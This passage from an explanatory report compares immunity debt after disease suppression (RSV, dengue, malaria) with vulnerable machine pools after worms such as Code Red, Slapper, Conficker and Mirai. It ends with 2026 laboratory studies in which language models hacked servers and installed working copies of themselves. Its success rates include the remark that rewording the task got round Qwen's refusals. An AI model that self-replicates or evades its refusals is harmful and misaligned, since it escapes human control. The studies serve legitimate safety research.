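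Other measurements show a smaller change. *Viral Immunity in Immunoglobulin Products* (2026) tracked antibodies in pooled donor plasma for six years and found only a subtle decline in those against RSV. But plasma donors are adults who have had RSV several times, so these results reveal little about toddlers who have never had it. *Effectiveness of Maternal Respiratory Syncytial Virus Vaccination in Conferring Infant Immunity* (2026) still describes the evidence for immunity debt as limited, and mentions changes in testing and in people's willingness to see a doctor as alternative explanations. Those changes could inflate case counts but would not easily explain a sixfold rise in hospital admissions among one-year-olds.

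The claim that lack of exposure weakened individual immune systems has much less support. If it had, we would expect children to be sicker when they caught RSV. Foley and colleagues found no meaningful increase in severity in Perth, and children with the most common RSV illnesses had slightly shorter hospital stays than in 2019. Australian children also were still exposed to some viruses, since rhinoviruses, which cause many colds, kept circulating there after a brief disruption.

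The severe bacterial infections in Sweden are harder to dismiss. An altered immune response could explain them, but so could a large wave of viral infections that led to more bacterial complications. Wong and colleagues describe how influenza A helps pneumococcal bacteria grow and invade, so an unusual influenza season could cause more of these complications even in children with normal immune systems.

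Supporters of immune theft point to studies of children after COVID-19. One study cited in *Long COVID's Impact on Patients, Workers, & Society* found 48 percent more streptococcal tonsillitis one to six months after infection, and 34 percent more in the following six months. Such comparisons can be biased, because parents who have a child tested for COVID-19 may also be quicker to take the child to a doctor with a sore throat. Wong and colleagues reviewed research on people and found that few studies were designed to detect interactions between infections and that many were prone to confounding. *Reshaping Our Knowledge* reports laboratory signs of disturbed immunity after COVID-19 but no clinical or epidemiological evidence that these caused the resurgence of RSV.

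Western Australia offers the clearest evidence that infections can rebound without any damage from COVID-19. The state had eliminated local transmission of COVID-19 months before RSV returned. In November and December 2020, the Perth hospital tested the children in its RSV count for COVID-19, and none tested positive. Influenza in Australia and pertussis in New Zealand also followed courses similar to those in the United States, although both countries largely kept COVID-19 out until late 2021. COVID-19 may still have added to later surges in places where most children had caught it. To measure any contribution, researchers would have to compare infected and uninfected children of the same age who were equally likely to see a doctor, but by 2023 uninfected children were hard to find.

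## Programme records: mosquito control in Singapore and Uganda

COVID-19 restrictions held other infections down for two or three years at most, but mosquito control has lasted much longer in some places. Since 1966, Singapore has continuously fought the mosquitoes that carry dengue, so its records cover suppression that continues. Northern Uganda sprayed houses against malaria for years, stopped in 2014, and sprayed once more in 2017, which makes its records useful for studying what happens when suppression ends.

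### Dengue in Singapore

Four related viruses, called serotypes, cause dengue. Infection with one serotype gives lifelong immunity to it but not to the other three, so a person can catch dengue up to four times. A severe form, dengue haemorrhagic fever, became a major cause of death among Singapore's children in the 1960s. The government responded by removing the standing water where *Aedes* mosquitoes breed, educating the public, and penalizing people who let mosquitoes breed on their property. *Dengue in Singapore from 2004 to 2016* (Rajarethinam, Ang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of homes with *Aedes* larvae fell from 48 percent in 1966 to 13 percent in 1973 and 0.7 percent in 2016. Reported dengue fell from 42 cases per 100,000 people in 1969 to between 3 and 10 by 1973.

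Incidence then stayed low for about 15 years. Dengue surged in the 1990s, even though mosquito control continued and larvae were still scarce. In *Dengue Prevention and 35 Years of Vector Control in Singapore*, Ooi, Goh and Gubler (2006) reported rates of illness in the 1990s and early 2000s several times those of the 1960s, and suggested that mosquito control might have made the problem worse. Singapore had more than 13,800 cases in 2005 and more than 31,000 in 2020. *Addressing Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices Toward Dengue Fever* (2026) reports 9,949 cases in 2023 and 13,610 in 2024. The 2024 figure is roughly 240 per 100,000 in a population of about 5.6 million, nearly six times the rate in 1969.

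A long lull followed by epidemics under continuing control is known in the theory as a honeymoon period. But control should reduce infections over the long run, so three decades of higher case counts need further explanation, unless infections fell while reported cases rose.

### Fewer infections, more reported cases

Antibody surveys suggest that the risk of dengue infection in Singapore fell significantly after 1966, while the share of people who had never had dengue rose, as did their average age. *Reconstructing historical changes in the force of infection of dengue fever* (Egger, Ooi and colleagues, 2008) used five surveys of 3,954 people, taken between 1982 and 2002, to estimate the yearly risk of infection for someone who has never had dengue. If a larger share of six-year-olds than five-year-olds have antibodies, the difference reflects infections in the one year when only the older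 children were alive. Repeating this comparison across all ages and surveys gives a history of the risk.

*Singapore's 5 decades of dengue prevention and control* (Ho, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the yearly risk of dengue infection fell from more than 0.1 in the 1960s to about 0.01 in the 2010s. The share of people aged 15 to 19 with dengue antibodies fell from 70 percent in the early 1980s to less than 20 percent from 1998 onward.

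The SIR model gives a rough estimate of the effect of a tenfold fall in risk, if dengue is treated as a single virus and people live for 60 years. When each susceptible person's annual risk of infection is 0.1, the susceptible share of the population settles at 14 percent, and about 1,430 people per 100,000 catch dengue each year. When the risk is 0.01, the susceptible share is 63 percent, and about 625 people per 100,000 catch it each year. Total infections fall by only 56 percent, although the risk falls by 90 percent, because more than four times as many people are susceptible. The larger susceptible share is also why dengue can persist even after mosquito control has cut transmission by three-quarters.

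Better reporting could hide a fall of that size. Doctors did not have to report ordinary dengue fever until 1977, and for decades they diagnosed it mostly from symptoms that many other illnesses share. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the authorities recorded one infection in 14 in 2005–2009 and one in six in 2014–2017, after rapid tests had become common. That improvement alone would more than double the case count and cancel out a 56 percent drop in infections. *Force of Infection and True Infection Rate of Dengue in Singapore* (Tan, Low and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the sizes of epidemics in different years cannot be fairly compared.

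Age adds to the effect, because young children often have dengue without noticeable illness, whereas adults are more likely to fall ill. A survey at a construction site shortly before Ooi and colleagues' article appeared found 27 workers with signs of recent infection, 24 of whom had seen a doctor. The workers volunteered, and those who had been ill may have been keener to take part. Suppression delays infection, so more people have their first infection as adults. Egger and colleagues consider this an important reason for the rise in cases. The additional illness is a real harm from lost immunity, but it can occur without any overshoot in infections.

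They also found a cycle of five to six years in both their estimated risk and the reported cases, but not in the share of homes with larvae. They took this as evidence that immunity drives the cycle. However, the cycle in estimated risk appears only when the model uses 43 separate yearly values, and a smooth curve with four parameters fitted the surveys almost as well, which weakens the evidence. Still, the peaks in the yearly values match peaks in case reports that the model did not use.

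### Other causes of Singapore's epidemics

Rajarethinam and colleagues found that each epidemic also came with a change in the dominant serotype. Serotype changes and low immunity overlap as explanations, because a serotype spreads most easily when few people are immune to it. In 2013, about 36 percent of people aged 16 to 60 had antibodies against serotype 1 and a similar share against serotype 2, but only 15 percent had them against serotype 3 and 8 percent against serotype 4. People may lack immunity to serotype 4 because mosquito control prevented their infections, or because that serotype was never common in Singapore. Some strains also spread better than others. A new strain of serotype 2 that took over in 2007 multiplied faster in laboratory cells than the strain it replaced.

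Mosquitoes could have changed in ways that larval inspections miss. *Public Health Responses to and Challenges for the Control of Dengue Transmission* reports that Singapore's *Aedes aegypti*, the main carrier, has become resistant to pyrethroids, the insecticides commonly used for fogging. But resistance should not affect the core of the programme, removing standing water. A second species, *Aedes albopictus*, lives in the island's greenery, but Egger and colleagues cite evidence that dengue cases cluster where *Aedes aegypti* lives.

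Ooi and colleagues thought lowered immunity could not fully explain dengue's return, and argued that much transmission had moved out of the home. In 1997 inspectors found larvae in 27 percent of schools but only 0.6 percent of apartments. In a survey of children in 1996–1997, 0.8 percent of those under six had antibodies, compared with 6.7 percent of those aged six to ten. The older children's extra years of exposure would explain only about a threefold difference. During the 2020 lockdown, however, dengue rose among working adults who stayed at home, though it fell among migrant workers confined to dormitories, away from construction sites. Where people catch dengue probably depends on the group and the period.

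Population growth and weather explain less. The population has tripled since the 1960s, but rates per head already account for that, though not for the effects of denser housing. Travel has also grown enormously, which brings in new strains and makes any gap in immunity more likely to lead to an epidemic. Rainfall has stayed nearly constant since 1980. Temperatures have risen, but the effect is uncertain because warmth makes the virus develop faster inside the mosquito, while extreme heat kills mosquitoes.

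In 2016 Singapore began releasing male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes that carry the bacterium *Wolbachia*. When they mate with wild females that lack it, the eggs do not hatch. Programmes elsewhere also release females, which spread the bacterium through the wild population and make the mosquitoes poorer carriers of dengue. In Singapore's pilot areas, mosquito numbers fell by 98 percent and dengue by 88 percent. By 2023 the releases covered about a million residents, and a randomized trial was under way. The releases do not make people immune to dengue, however. Ho and colleagues expect any successful mosquito control to lower immunity, which would make still stronger control necessary, and they call for better vaccines alongside it.

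### When Uganda stopped spraying

Apac, a district in northern Uganda, had some of the most intense malaria transmission ever measured, with more than 1,500 infectious bites per person per year in 2002. From August 2010 to May 2014, workers sprayed more than 90 percent of houses with the insecticide bendiocarb about every six months. The programme then moved to other districts, and in June 2014 the government gave out bed nets to try to preserve the gains. *Resurgence of malaria following discontinuation of indoor residual spraying of insecticide* (Raouf, Mpimbaza and colleagues, 2017) tracks malaria test results at a health centre and a hospital.

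Before the bendiocarb spraying, between 59 and 82 percent of the children under five tested at the health centre each month had malaria. Spraying reduced this share to as little as 10 percent. It began to rise in the fourth month after the last round and reached 79 percent within 18 months, which was within its earlier range. Among older patients, the share of positive tests reached 65 percent, above the maximum of 54 percent before spraying. Raouf and colleagues suggest that these patients had lost some of their immunity to uncomplicated malaria. The difference between age groups is consistent with this, since small children have little immunity to lose. After spraying ended, a smaller share of hospital malaria patients had severe disease than during spraying.

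This is weak evidence of an overshoot. The excess comes from one health centre, which had also begun to use rapid tests that can stay positive for weeks after treatment. The share of positive tests also depends on how many people come in with other fevers. A cumulative overshoot is also unlikely. If spraying had cut malaria by 80 percent for four years, malaria would then have had to stay at twice its old level for more than three years to offset the cases prevented.

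*The impact of stopping and starting indoor residual spraying on malaria burden* (Namuganga, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) counts malaria cases at 14 clinics, some of which appear in more than one comparison. It adjusts for rainfall, season, testing and the number of patients with other complaints.

| Change in spraying | Clinics | Compared with | Malaria cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped in 2014 | 3 | The last year of spraying | 5.2 times as many in months 10–31 |
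| One round in 2017 | 9 | The year before that round | 83% fewer in months 8–12; about the same in months 23–31 |
| Started in 2014–2015 and continued | 5 | The year before spraying | 85% fewer in years 4 and 5 |

The fivefold increase in the first row compares unsprayed years with a year of successful suppression, so it measures a rebound but doesn't show whether malaria rose past its earlier level. The official declaration of an epidemic in ten northern districts in June 2015 has the same problem. Okullo, Matovu and colleagues (2017), in *Malaria incidence among children less than 5 years during and after cessation*, explain that an epidemic meant a monthly incidence more than one standard deviation above the average of the previous five years, and spraying had suppressed malaria for most of those years.

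The second row is a better test because the comparison year had no spraying. Once the single round wore off, cases settled at 1.06 times their earlier level, with a 95 percent range of 0.92 to 1.21. An overshoot of more than about a fifth is therefore unlikely in those nine months, although two years of partial suppression may be too short to erode much immunity. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports a similar result from an earlier trial at Garki in northern Nigeria, where incidence quickly returned to its former level after spraying and preventive drugs ended. Raouf and colleagues mention a slower return in Tanzania, where a spraying programme ended in 1959 and the expected resurgence took several years, apparently because the mosquitoes had changed and people were using more malaria drugs.

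### A resurgence while spraying continued

The largest overshoot happened in eastern Uganda, where spraying never stopped. *Measures of malaria transmission, infection, and disease* reports that in Nagongera, part of Tororo District, five years of spraying cut infectious bites from 238 per person per year to 0.43, and malaria episodes from 3 per person per year to 0.05. In 2020 the programme switched to clothianidin-based insecticides, and malaria surged. According to *Dramatic resurgence of malaria after 7 years of intensive vector control interventions*, the local health centre averaged 419 cases a month before spraying, 56 after five years of it, and 1,591 after the switch.

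This may even have been a cumulative overshoot, with the resurgence adding more cases than the programme had prevented. Namuganga and colleagues' counts imply an average of about 85 cases a month at this health centre during the first five years, which adds up to roughly 20,000 fewer cases than if the old level had continued. At 1,591 cases a month, the excess over the old level would cancel that reduction in about 17 months, and the resurgence lasted from 2020 to 2022. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of counts and assumes that malaria would otherwise have stayed at its old level.

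Nagongera was also an extreme case. *Resurgence of malaria in Uganda despite sustained indoor residual spraying* (Epstein, Maiteki-Sebuguzi and colleagues, 2022) found that across the sprayed sites, cases in the first nine months of the seventh year were 39 percent above the level before spraying (95 percent range, 3 percent below to 97 percent above). Nine months of excess cases at that level could not offset the reduction in cases over the earlier years.

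Insecticide failure is the most obvious cause of the resurgence. *Significant variations in tolerance to clothianidin and pirimiphos-methyl* reports that *Anopheles funestus*, one of the two main groups of malaria mosquitoes, was resistant to clothianidin and multiplied more than the other group during the resurgence. When the programme returned to its previous insecticide, pirimiphos-methyl, in 2023, both *Anopheles funestus* and malaria declined. Poor spraying is a less likely cause, because 70 to 80 percent of houses tested in 2023 had enough insecticide on their walls.

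But if spraying had only stopped working, cases should have returned to about 419 a month. The cases above that level must come from more mosquitoes than before, more patients coming to the clinic, or weaker immunity. Population growth could contribute, but the population would have had to nearly quadruple to explain all of them. Weaker immunity is plausible because by 2017–2019 people had only one-sixtieth as many malaria episodes a year as before spraying, but how much it contributed is unknown.

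### Telling an immunity gap from other causes

The decline in 2023 does not show whether spraying had eroded immunity, because killing mosquitoes reduces malaria either way. A better test is to measure exposure and illness separately. Insecticide resistance, a change of mosquito species or heavier rain would give people more infectious bites, whereas lost immunity would make them ill more often for the same number of bites. The Nagongera researchers collected suitable data from 667 people living near the border with Busia, a district that has never been sprayed. They trapped mosquitoes in people's homes every two weeks, tested residents for parasites every 28 days and recorded their illnesses. If spraying had eroded immunity, residents on the sprayed side should have had more illness per infectious bite than people of the same age across the border.

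In Singapore, repeated blood tests on the same people would detect infections even in those who did not fall ill or see a doctor. If infections held steady while reported cases rose, the cause would be better reporting or the shift to older patients. Tests for each serotype would also help explain an epidemic that follows a change of serotype. If people who grew up before 1966 have antibodies against the new serotype and younger people do not, mosquito control has probably left the younger people without immunity. If both groups lack the antibodies, the serotype was probably never common there, and people would have been susceptible even without mosquito control. Researchers would have to analyse immigrants separately, because their antibodies reflect the places where they grew up.

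## Internet measurements: computer worms and the supply of unpatched machines

Researchers can often test remotely whether a computer is vulnerable by sending it a harmless message to which patched and unpatched software respond differently, whereas testing whether a person is susceptible to a disease takes a blood sample. Studies of computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help, can therefore include direct counts of susceptible hosts before and after an outbreak, which the malaria and dengue records mostly lack.

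### Epidemic models for computers

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the SIS model to computer viruses in 1991. A cleaned computer could catch the same virus again from the next infected disk. Because recovery left no immunity, the number of infected machines could not rebound past its endemic level.

For a worm that exploits a software flaw, the model also needs patching. Let V be the number of machines with the flaw and I the number of those that are infected. Each infected machine contacts β machines a year, chosen at random from N. Owners restart infected machines at a rate r, which clears the worm but leaves the flaw, and they patch or scrap machines at a rate p, whether infected or not. If A new vulnerable machines come online each year, then

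dI/dt = βI(V − I)/N − (r + p)I

dV/dt = A − pV.

The second equation does not contain I, so suppression does not change the number of vulnerable machines, however long it lasts. The rebound therefore cannot exceed the level of infection that an unsuppressed worm would have had on the same date.

That changes if attacks prompt owners to patch. The rate p is then the sum of p₀, which continues regardless, and p₁, which exists only while attacks are visible. While the worm circulates, V settles at A/(p₀ + p₁), and under suppression it rises towards A/p₀. If attacks double the rate at which machines leave the pool, long suppression doubles the number of vulnerable machines, but if they raise the rate by only a tenth, the pool grows by a tenth.

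Both equations assume that machines mix evenly. In 2001, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed how much uneven mixing can matter when a few machines have a great many connections. A machine with many connections is more likely to catch an infection and then passes it to more others, so R0 is proportional to the average of the squared number of connections, divided by the average number. If 990 of 1,000 machines have two connections each and the other ten have 200 each, the average is about four but the ratio is about 101, so an infection spreads roughly 25 times as easily as it would if every machine had four connections. In an idealized network whose largest hubs keep growing with its size, the ratio has no upper limit and the threshold shrinks to zero, while in a real network the threshold is very low but above zero.

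Hubs matter most for malware that follows existing links, such as the contacts in an address book. Many worms instead try internet addresses at random, so even mixing is a fair approximation for them.

Even so, a model that fits the data may reveal little about why an outbreak ended. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tried several epidemic models on almost six years of records of the worm Conficker. The basic SIR model assumes that no computer is infected twice, yet it fitted reasonably well even though some companies had serious trouble with reinfection. For some countries, different combinations of rates fitted equally well. Direct measurements of patching are more informative.

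### Code Red's scheduled pause

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the version that spread most widely appeared on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), tracked it by watching for infected machines that happened to contact a large block of unused internet addresses. They counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours.

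The worm spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flooded the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and was then inactive until the next month. Transmission therefore stopped at midnight on 19 July and resumed on 1 August, and this pause is a natural experiment. On the first day of the second wave, Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses, 23 percent fewer than in July.

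Patching can explain the decline. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, the researchers chose 10,000 of the addresses infected in July and tested them for the flaw. The patched share rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points a day in the last week of July and was about 32 percent when the worm returned. If the July machines had been the only vulnerable ones, about 244,000 would have remained vulnerable. The second wave was somewhat larger than that, probably because it had a full day to spread, whereas in July the worm was still infecting new machines when it reached its programmed stop date.

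Fewer machines were susceptible after the twelve-day pause than before it. The pause could not create an immunity gap, because infection with Code Red did not make a machine immune. The worm existed only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it but left the machine open to reinfection. On 19 July the worm was so active that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. The pause was also too short for many new vulnerable servers to appear.

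Patching a third of the machines did little to slow the second wave, because the worm could spread with far fewer vulnerable machines than remained. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) cites a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red, so each infected machine initially infected about 1.1 others an hour. At that rate, a machine switched off after a day of infection would have infected about 27 others, and owners would have had to patch more than 96 percent of vulnerable machines to prevent an outbreak.

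It is less clear whether the worm's return made people patch faster. The patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent, and Moore and colleagues conclude that it increased significantly only once the worm was spreading again. They call the earlier response sluggish, even though heavy news coverage had warned of the date. But had patching continued at 1.5 points a day, the share would still have reached 64 percent around 22 August, before the survey ended. A second worm, CodeRedII, also began exploiting the same flaw on 4 August, so owners who patched after that date may have been responding to either worm or to neither.

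The survey also tested addresses rather than machines. Internet providers often give a computer a new address when it reconnects, so one machine can appear many times. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. These address changes hardly affect the comparison between the two waves, since they counted each wave within a single day. The changes do make the patching figures less certain, because an address that belonged to an infected machine in July may have belonged to a different machine in August.

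### Slapper and the two waves of patching

The Slapper worm provides a better test of what makes people patch, because it appeared more than six weeks after the flaw it exploited was announced. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a program that many web servers use for encryption, and it let an attacker take over the server. The OpenSSL team announced the flaw and released a fix on 30 July 2002. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed 891 servers from that day on.

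He found them by searching Google for secure web pages containing words chosen at random from a dictionary. Twice a day he sent each server a message one byte longer than the protocol allows. Patched servers rejected the message, while unpatched ones accepted it without harm. Because he tested for the flaw directly, he could tell that a server had been patched even when the patch left its version number unchanged.

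The table shows the share of servers that remained vulnerable. The late September figure comes from *Due Diligence?*, Rescorla's own summary on the technology site Slashdot. The November figure comes from a news report, *Security holes aren't being filled* (Lemos, 2002).

| Date in 2002 | Days since the announcement | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | 1 | About 84% |
| 6 August | 7 | 77–80% |
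| 13 August | 14 | More than two-thirds |
| 26 August | 27 | 60% |
| 13 September (Slapper appears) | 45 | Almost 60% |
| 27 September | 59 | About a third |
| 19 November | 112 | About three in ten |

Patching had almost stopped by the time the worm appeared. The curve that Rescorla fitted to the first four weeks levels off at 60 percent. If that trend had continued, the vulnerable share would have dropped by only about 0.2 percentage points in the two weeks after 13 September, but it dropped by about 25 points. Although there was no comparison group of servers free of the threat, the worm is the only obvious explanation for such a sudden change.

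Rescorla concludes that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they learn of a flaw, those who wait until someone is exploiting it, and those who do nothing. Ignorance probably does not explain why the second group waited, because news of the worm came through the same channels as news of the flaw. Waiting can also be sensible, because patches sometimes break other things and many flaws never lead to an attack.

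The middle group is the best evidence that suppression could enlarge the pool of vulnerable machines. Without Slapper, about 60 percent of these servers would have stayed vulnerable instead of 33 percent, or 1.8 times as many. That ratio comes from one flaw and one worm, and it applies only to flaws that a worm would otherwise have exploited. Rescorla expected these administrators to be more careful than average because they had chosen to install security software and ran Unix systems, whose administrators had a reputation for experience.

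Why administrators patched matters as much as how many did. A disease immunizes only the people it infects, so preventing 99 percent of infections prevents about 99 percent of the resulting immunity. But most administrators who patched in September were probably responding to news of Slapper rather than to an infection on their own machines. If a suppressed threat still causes an occasional well-publicized outbreak, many owners may keep patching. They would lose this prompt mainly if suppression worked so well that they stopped hearing about attacks.

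A few organizations also made decisions for many machines. Among operators with the fewest servers, 71 percent of servers were still vulnerable after four weeks, compared with 15 percent of the 69 servers at Verio, a large hosting company. Another hosting company, Alabanza, patched none of its servers when the flaw was announced and all of them when the worm appeared. The number of vulnerable machines can therefore change abruptly when one company changes its policy, and a sample of a few hundred servers represents fewer independent decisions than its size suggests.

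Servers that were already out of date also tended to stay unfixed. Administrators fixed 70 percent of the servers that had been running the latest version of OpenSSL, but none of those running the oldest versions. The unfixed machines included servers at universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers, so not all of them were abandoned. Almost nobody used a simpler remedy, changing one setting to switch off an outdated feature.

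### Conficker's slow decline

A machine that nobody patches or cleans may remain a hazard for years. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. About a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A later version also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, so the patch alone did not always keep it out.

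Infected machines looked for instructions at a new list of web addresses every day. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and took control of the addresses. This cut nearly all the machines off from the attackers and let the group record which machines were infected. The attackers eventually abandoned the infected machines. Asghari and colleagues used the records from February 2009 to September 2014 to see how quickly infected machines disappeared when no attacker was trying to keep them.

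The worm kept spreading by itself until about the end of 2010, when it seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. The number of infected machines then fell by 37 percent a year in the median of 62 countries, halving in about a year and a half. The decline was about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 percent in the fastest. Nearly a million infected machines remained six years after the outbreak.

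In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it infected. So people with infected machines were less likely than other users of those versions to upgrade or replace them. Countries with national centres that help internet providers notify and assist owners of infected machines did not clean up significantly faster than countries without them.

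Participants in the German and Dutch programmes told Asghari and colleagues that they had passed the Conficker records to internet providers. Asghari and colleagues suggest that the providers may have ignored the records because the attackers had already lost control. If so, successful suppression weakened the incentive to clean up, much as a quiet period might discourage patching. Two North American providers that did notify customers said that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their machines.

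Preventing a Conficker infection would not have created an immunity gap. The worm disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, so an infected machine was probably more vulnerable to other malware than an uninfected one. Asghari and colleagues compared their Conficker records with records of a newer threat, GameoverZeus, and found that 15 percent of the addresses with GameoverZeus infections also had Conficker infections. When they matched addresses day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, the overlap was 6 percent. Both figures are high, given that each program had infected only a small share of internet users.

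### Mirai and the return of cleaned devices

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It tried internet addresses at random and attempted to log in to each device it found with ten passwords from a list of 62 common or factory-set ones. On 1 August 2016 it infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours.

Like Code Red, Mirai did not survive a restart. But restarting a camera does not change its factory password, so the device can be reinfected as soon as it is back online. This is very close to the SIS model. Antonakakis and colleagues found that infections levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, without the deep trough that follows an infection that makes its hosts immune. A month of suppression would therefore have opened no immunity gap.

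Infection with Mirai gave a device some temporary protection from other malware, because Mirai shut down competing malware and closed the services through which rivals could log in. After someone published its source code at the end of September, several operators ran their own versions and competed for the same devices. Defenders who remove one version may therefore leave more devices open to the others, even if the total number of vulnerable devices stays the same.

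In late November, one operator added an attack on a flaw in home routers, and the number of infections briefly reached 600,000. Mirai could infect these additional devices because an attacker had found a new way to infect them, not because they had accumulated through neglect during a quiet period. Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon afterwards, and infections fell, though not immediately, possibly because the routers had to restart before the patch took effect.

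By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. The decline was concentrated in a few networks. Infections at Telefónica Colombia dropped by 98.5 percent from their level in late September, and at the Vietnamese company VNPT by 90 percent. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some network operators intervened. Device owners acting separately would be unlikely to produce such large differences between networks.

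### What drains and refills the pool

Automatic updates can remove machines from the vulnerable pool whether or not anyone has heard of an attack. The Conficker worm provides indirect evidence that they help. After adjusting for the share of people who used the affected versions of Windows, Asghari and colleagues found that infections peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in those with low rates. People with unlicensed copies often switch off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. A comparison between countries cannot prove that this caused the difference, but the result is consistent with the worm's dependence on unpatched machines.

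The administrators in Rescorla's study had to install fixes themselves or ask their hosting company to. Where software now updates itself, p₀ is higher and attacks should make less difference, so the ratio of 1.8 probably overstates the effect of suppression on those machines. The ratio may still be a reasonable guide for servers that people update by hand. Manufacturers had no effective way to deliver patches to many of the devices that Mirai infected, so even a worried owner could do little except unplug the device or, if it allowed this, change the password.

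People also replace computers when there are no attacks, which limits how long vulnerable machines can build up. Suppose neglected machines leave the pool at 37 percent a year, the rate for infected machines in the median country after Conficker's peak. The average machine then stays for about two years. If new ones arrive at a steady rate, the pool levels off at roughly two years' worth of arrivals and gets nine-tenths of the way there in five years. By contrast, in the human example with a 60-year lifespan, susceptible people were still accumulating after 60 years of suppression. Twenty years without attacks would therefore not leave twenty years' worth of vulnerable computers, unless cameras, routers and industrial equipment stay in use much longer than the machines that Conficker infected.

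Disconnecting a machine, or blocking the traffic that could infect it, works faster than patching or replacing it. During the Code Red outbreak, some internet providers temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers. But blocking is a non-immunizing control, because it leaves the flaw in place. When the provider lifts the block, every unpatched machine behind it becomes reachable again at the same time. If providers rely on blocking for years and owners stop patching because of it, vulnerable machines could accumulate where an outside survey cannot detect them.

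New machines add to the supply of vulnerable computers, and so do mistakes in setting them up. The number of active Code Red infections rose sharply at about eight every morning, local time, and fell again as people went home. Web servers normally run all night, so Moore and colleagues suspect that many of these machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Such users are unlikely to install a patch for it, even if they hear about the worm in the news.

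A newly discovered flaw can enlarge the pool of vulnerable machines much faster than owners neglecting to install patches. Even a fully patched machine becomes vulnerable as soon as an attacker learns of an unfixed flaw in its software, and millions of other machines may run the same software. A large outbreak after a long quiet period therefore does not by itself show that suppression let vulnerable machines accumulate. Researchers would also have to show that the outbreak exploited old flaws, and that owners had left more of those flaws unpatched than they did when attacks were common.

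## Laboratory tests of self-replicating AI

Code Red and Slapper each exploited a single flaw, so machines without that flaw were safe from them. A worm directed by an AI model can look for a different weakness on each machine it reaches, so more machines are vulnerable to it from the start. In 2026, several groups built programs of this kind in isolated networks, and their results provide some of the numbers needed for an epidemic model.

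In the worm model with patching, an outbreak initially grows at βV/N − (r + p). For an AI worm, βV/N is the number of attempts each copy makes per year, times the share of attempts that reach a machine able to host another copy, times the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The losses, r + p, cover everything that ends a copy, from a restart to a patch. Researchers have measured success per attempt fairly well and time per copy roughly, but they know much less about how many machines are suitable and how quickly copies would disappear.

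### Success per attempt

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran more than 1,000 trials at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. In each trial, they told a language model with command-line access to break into another server and install a working language model there. The researchers had planted one easily exploited weakness in the target, which had no defences. Some of the attacking models were Qwen models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and these models copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

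| Attacking model | Model installed | Trials | Full control of the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6 percent with Opus 4 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6 in nine months. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target every time, but it usually failed to transfer the weights and start the new model. Opus 4.6 improved at those later steps. The success rate of OpenAI's models also rose, from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4.

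These percentages leave out trials in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and if refusals count as failures, its success rate is 15 percent. The Qwen models also refused often, but inconsistently. Changing the stated purpose of the task could avoid their refusals, so such refusals would not reliably stop someone who wanted the program to spread.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of trials against a second target and 6 percent against a third. Each target had a different weakness, so the lower rates do not show that the copies were less capable than the original. The copies gained full control of the second target in 94 percent of trials, more often than the original had gained full control of the first.

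*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a worm on a more varied network at the University of Toronto. The network's 33 virtual machines imitated a company's servers, office computers and small devices, and each had at least one planted weakness. In 15 runs of seven days, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and installed working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. Only 44 percent of individual attempts to break in succeeded, but the copies continued to make new attempts after failures.

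About ten machines remained uncompromised after a week. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, four attempts per machine would be enough to break into 90 percent of the network, so the 44 percent must be an average over easy machines and very hard ones. An epidemic model that applies one success rate to every machine would therefore overestimate how far such a worm spreads.

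The Toronto worm also exploited flaws that became public only after its language model was trained. When given the published information about these flaws, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three additional machines. Some newly announced flaws could therefore add to the pool of vulnerable computers within days, without anyone writing a new worm.

### Time per copy

In the Palisade trials, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

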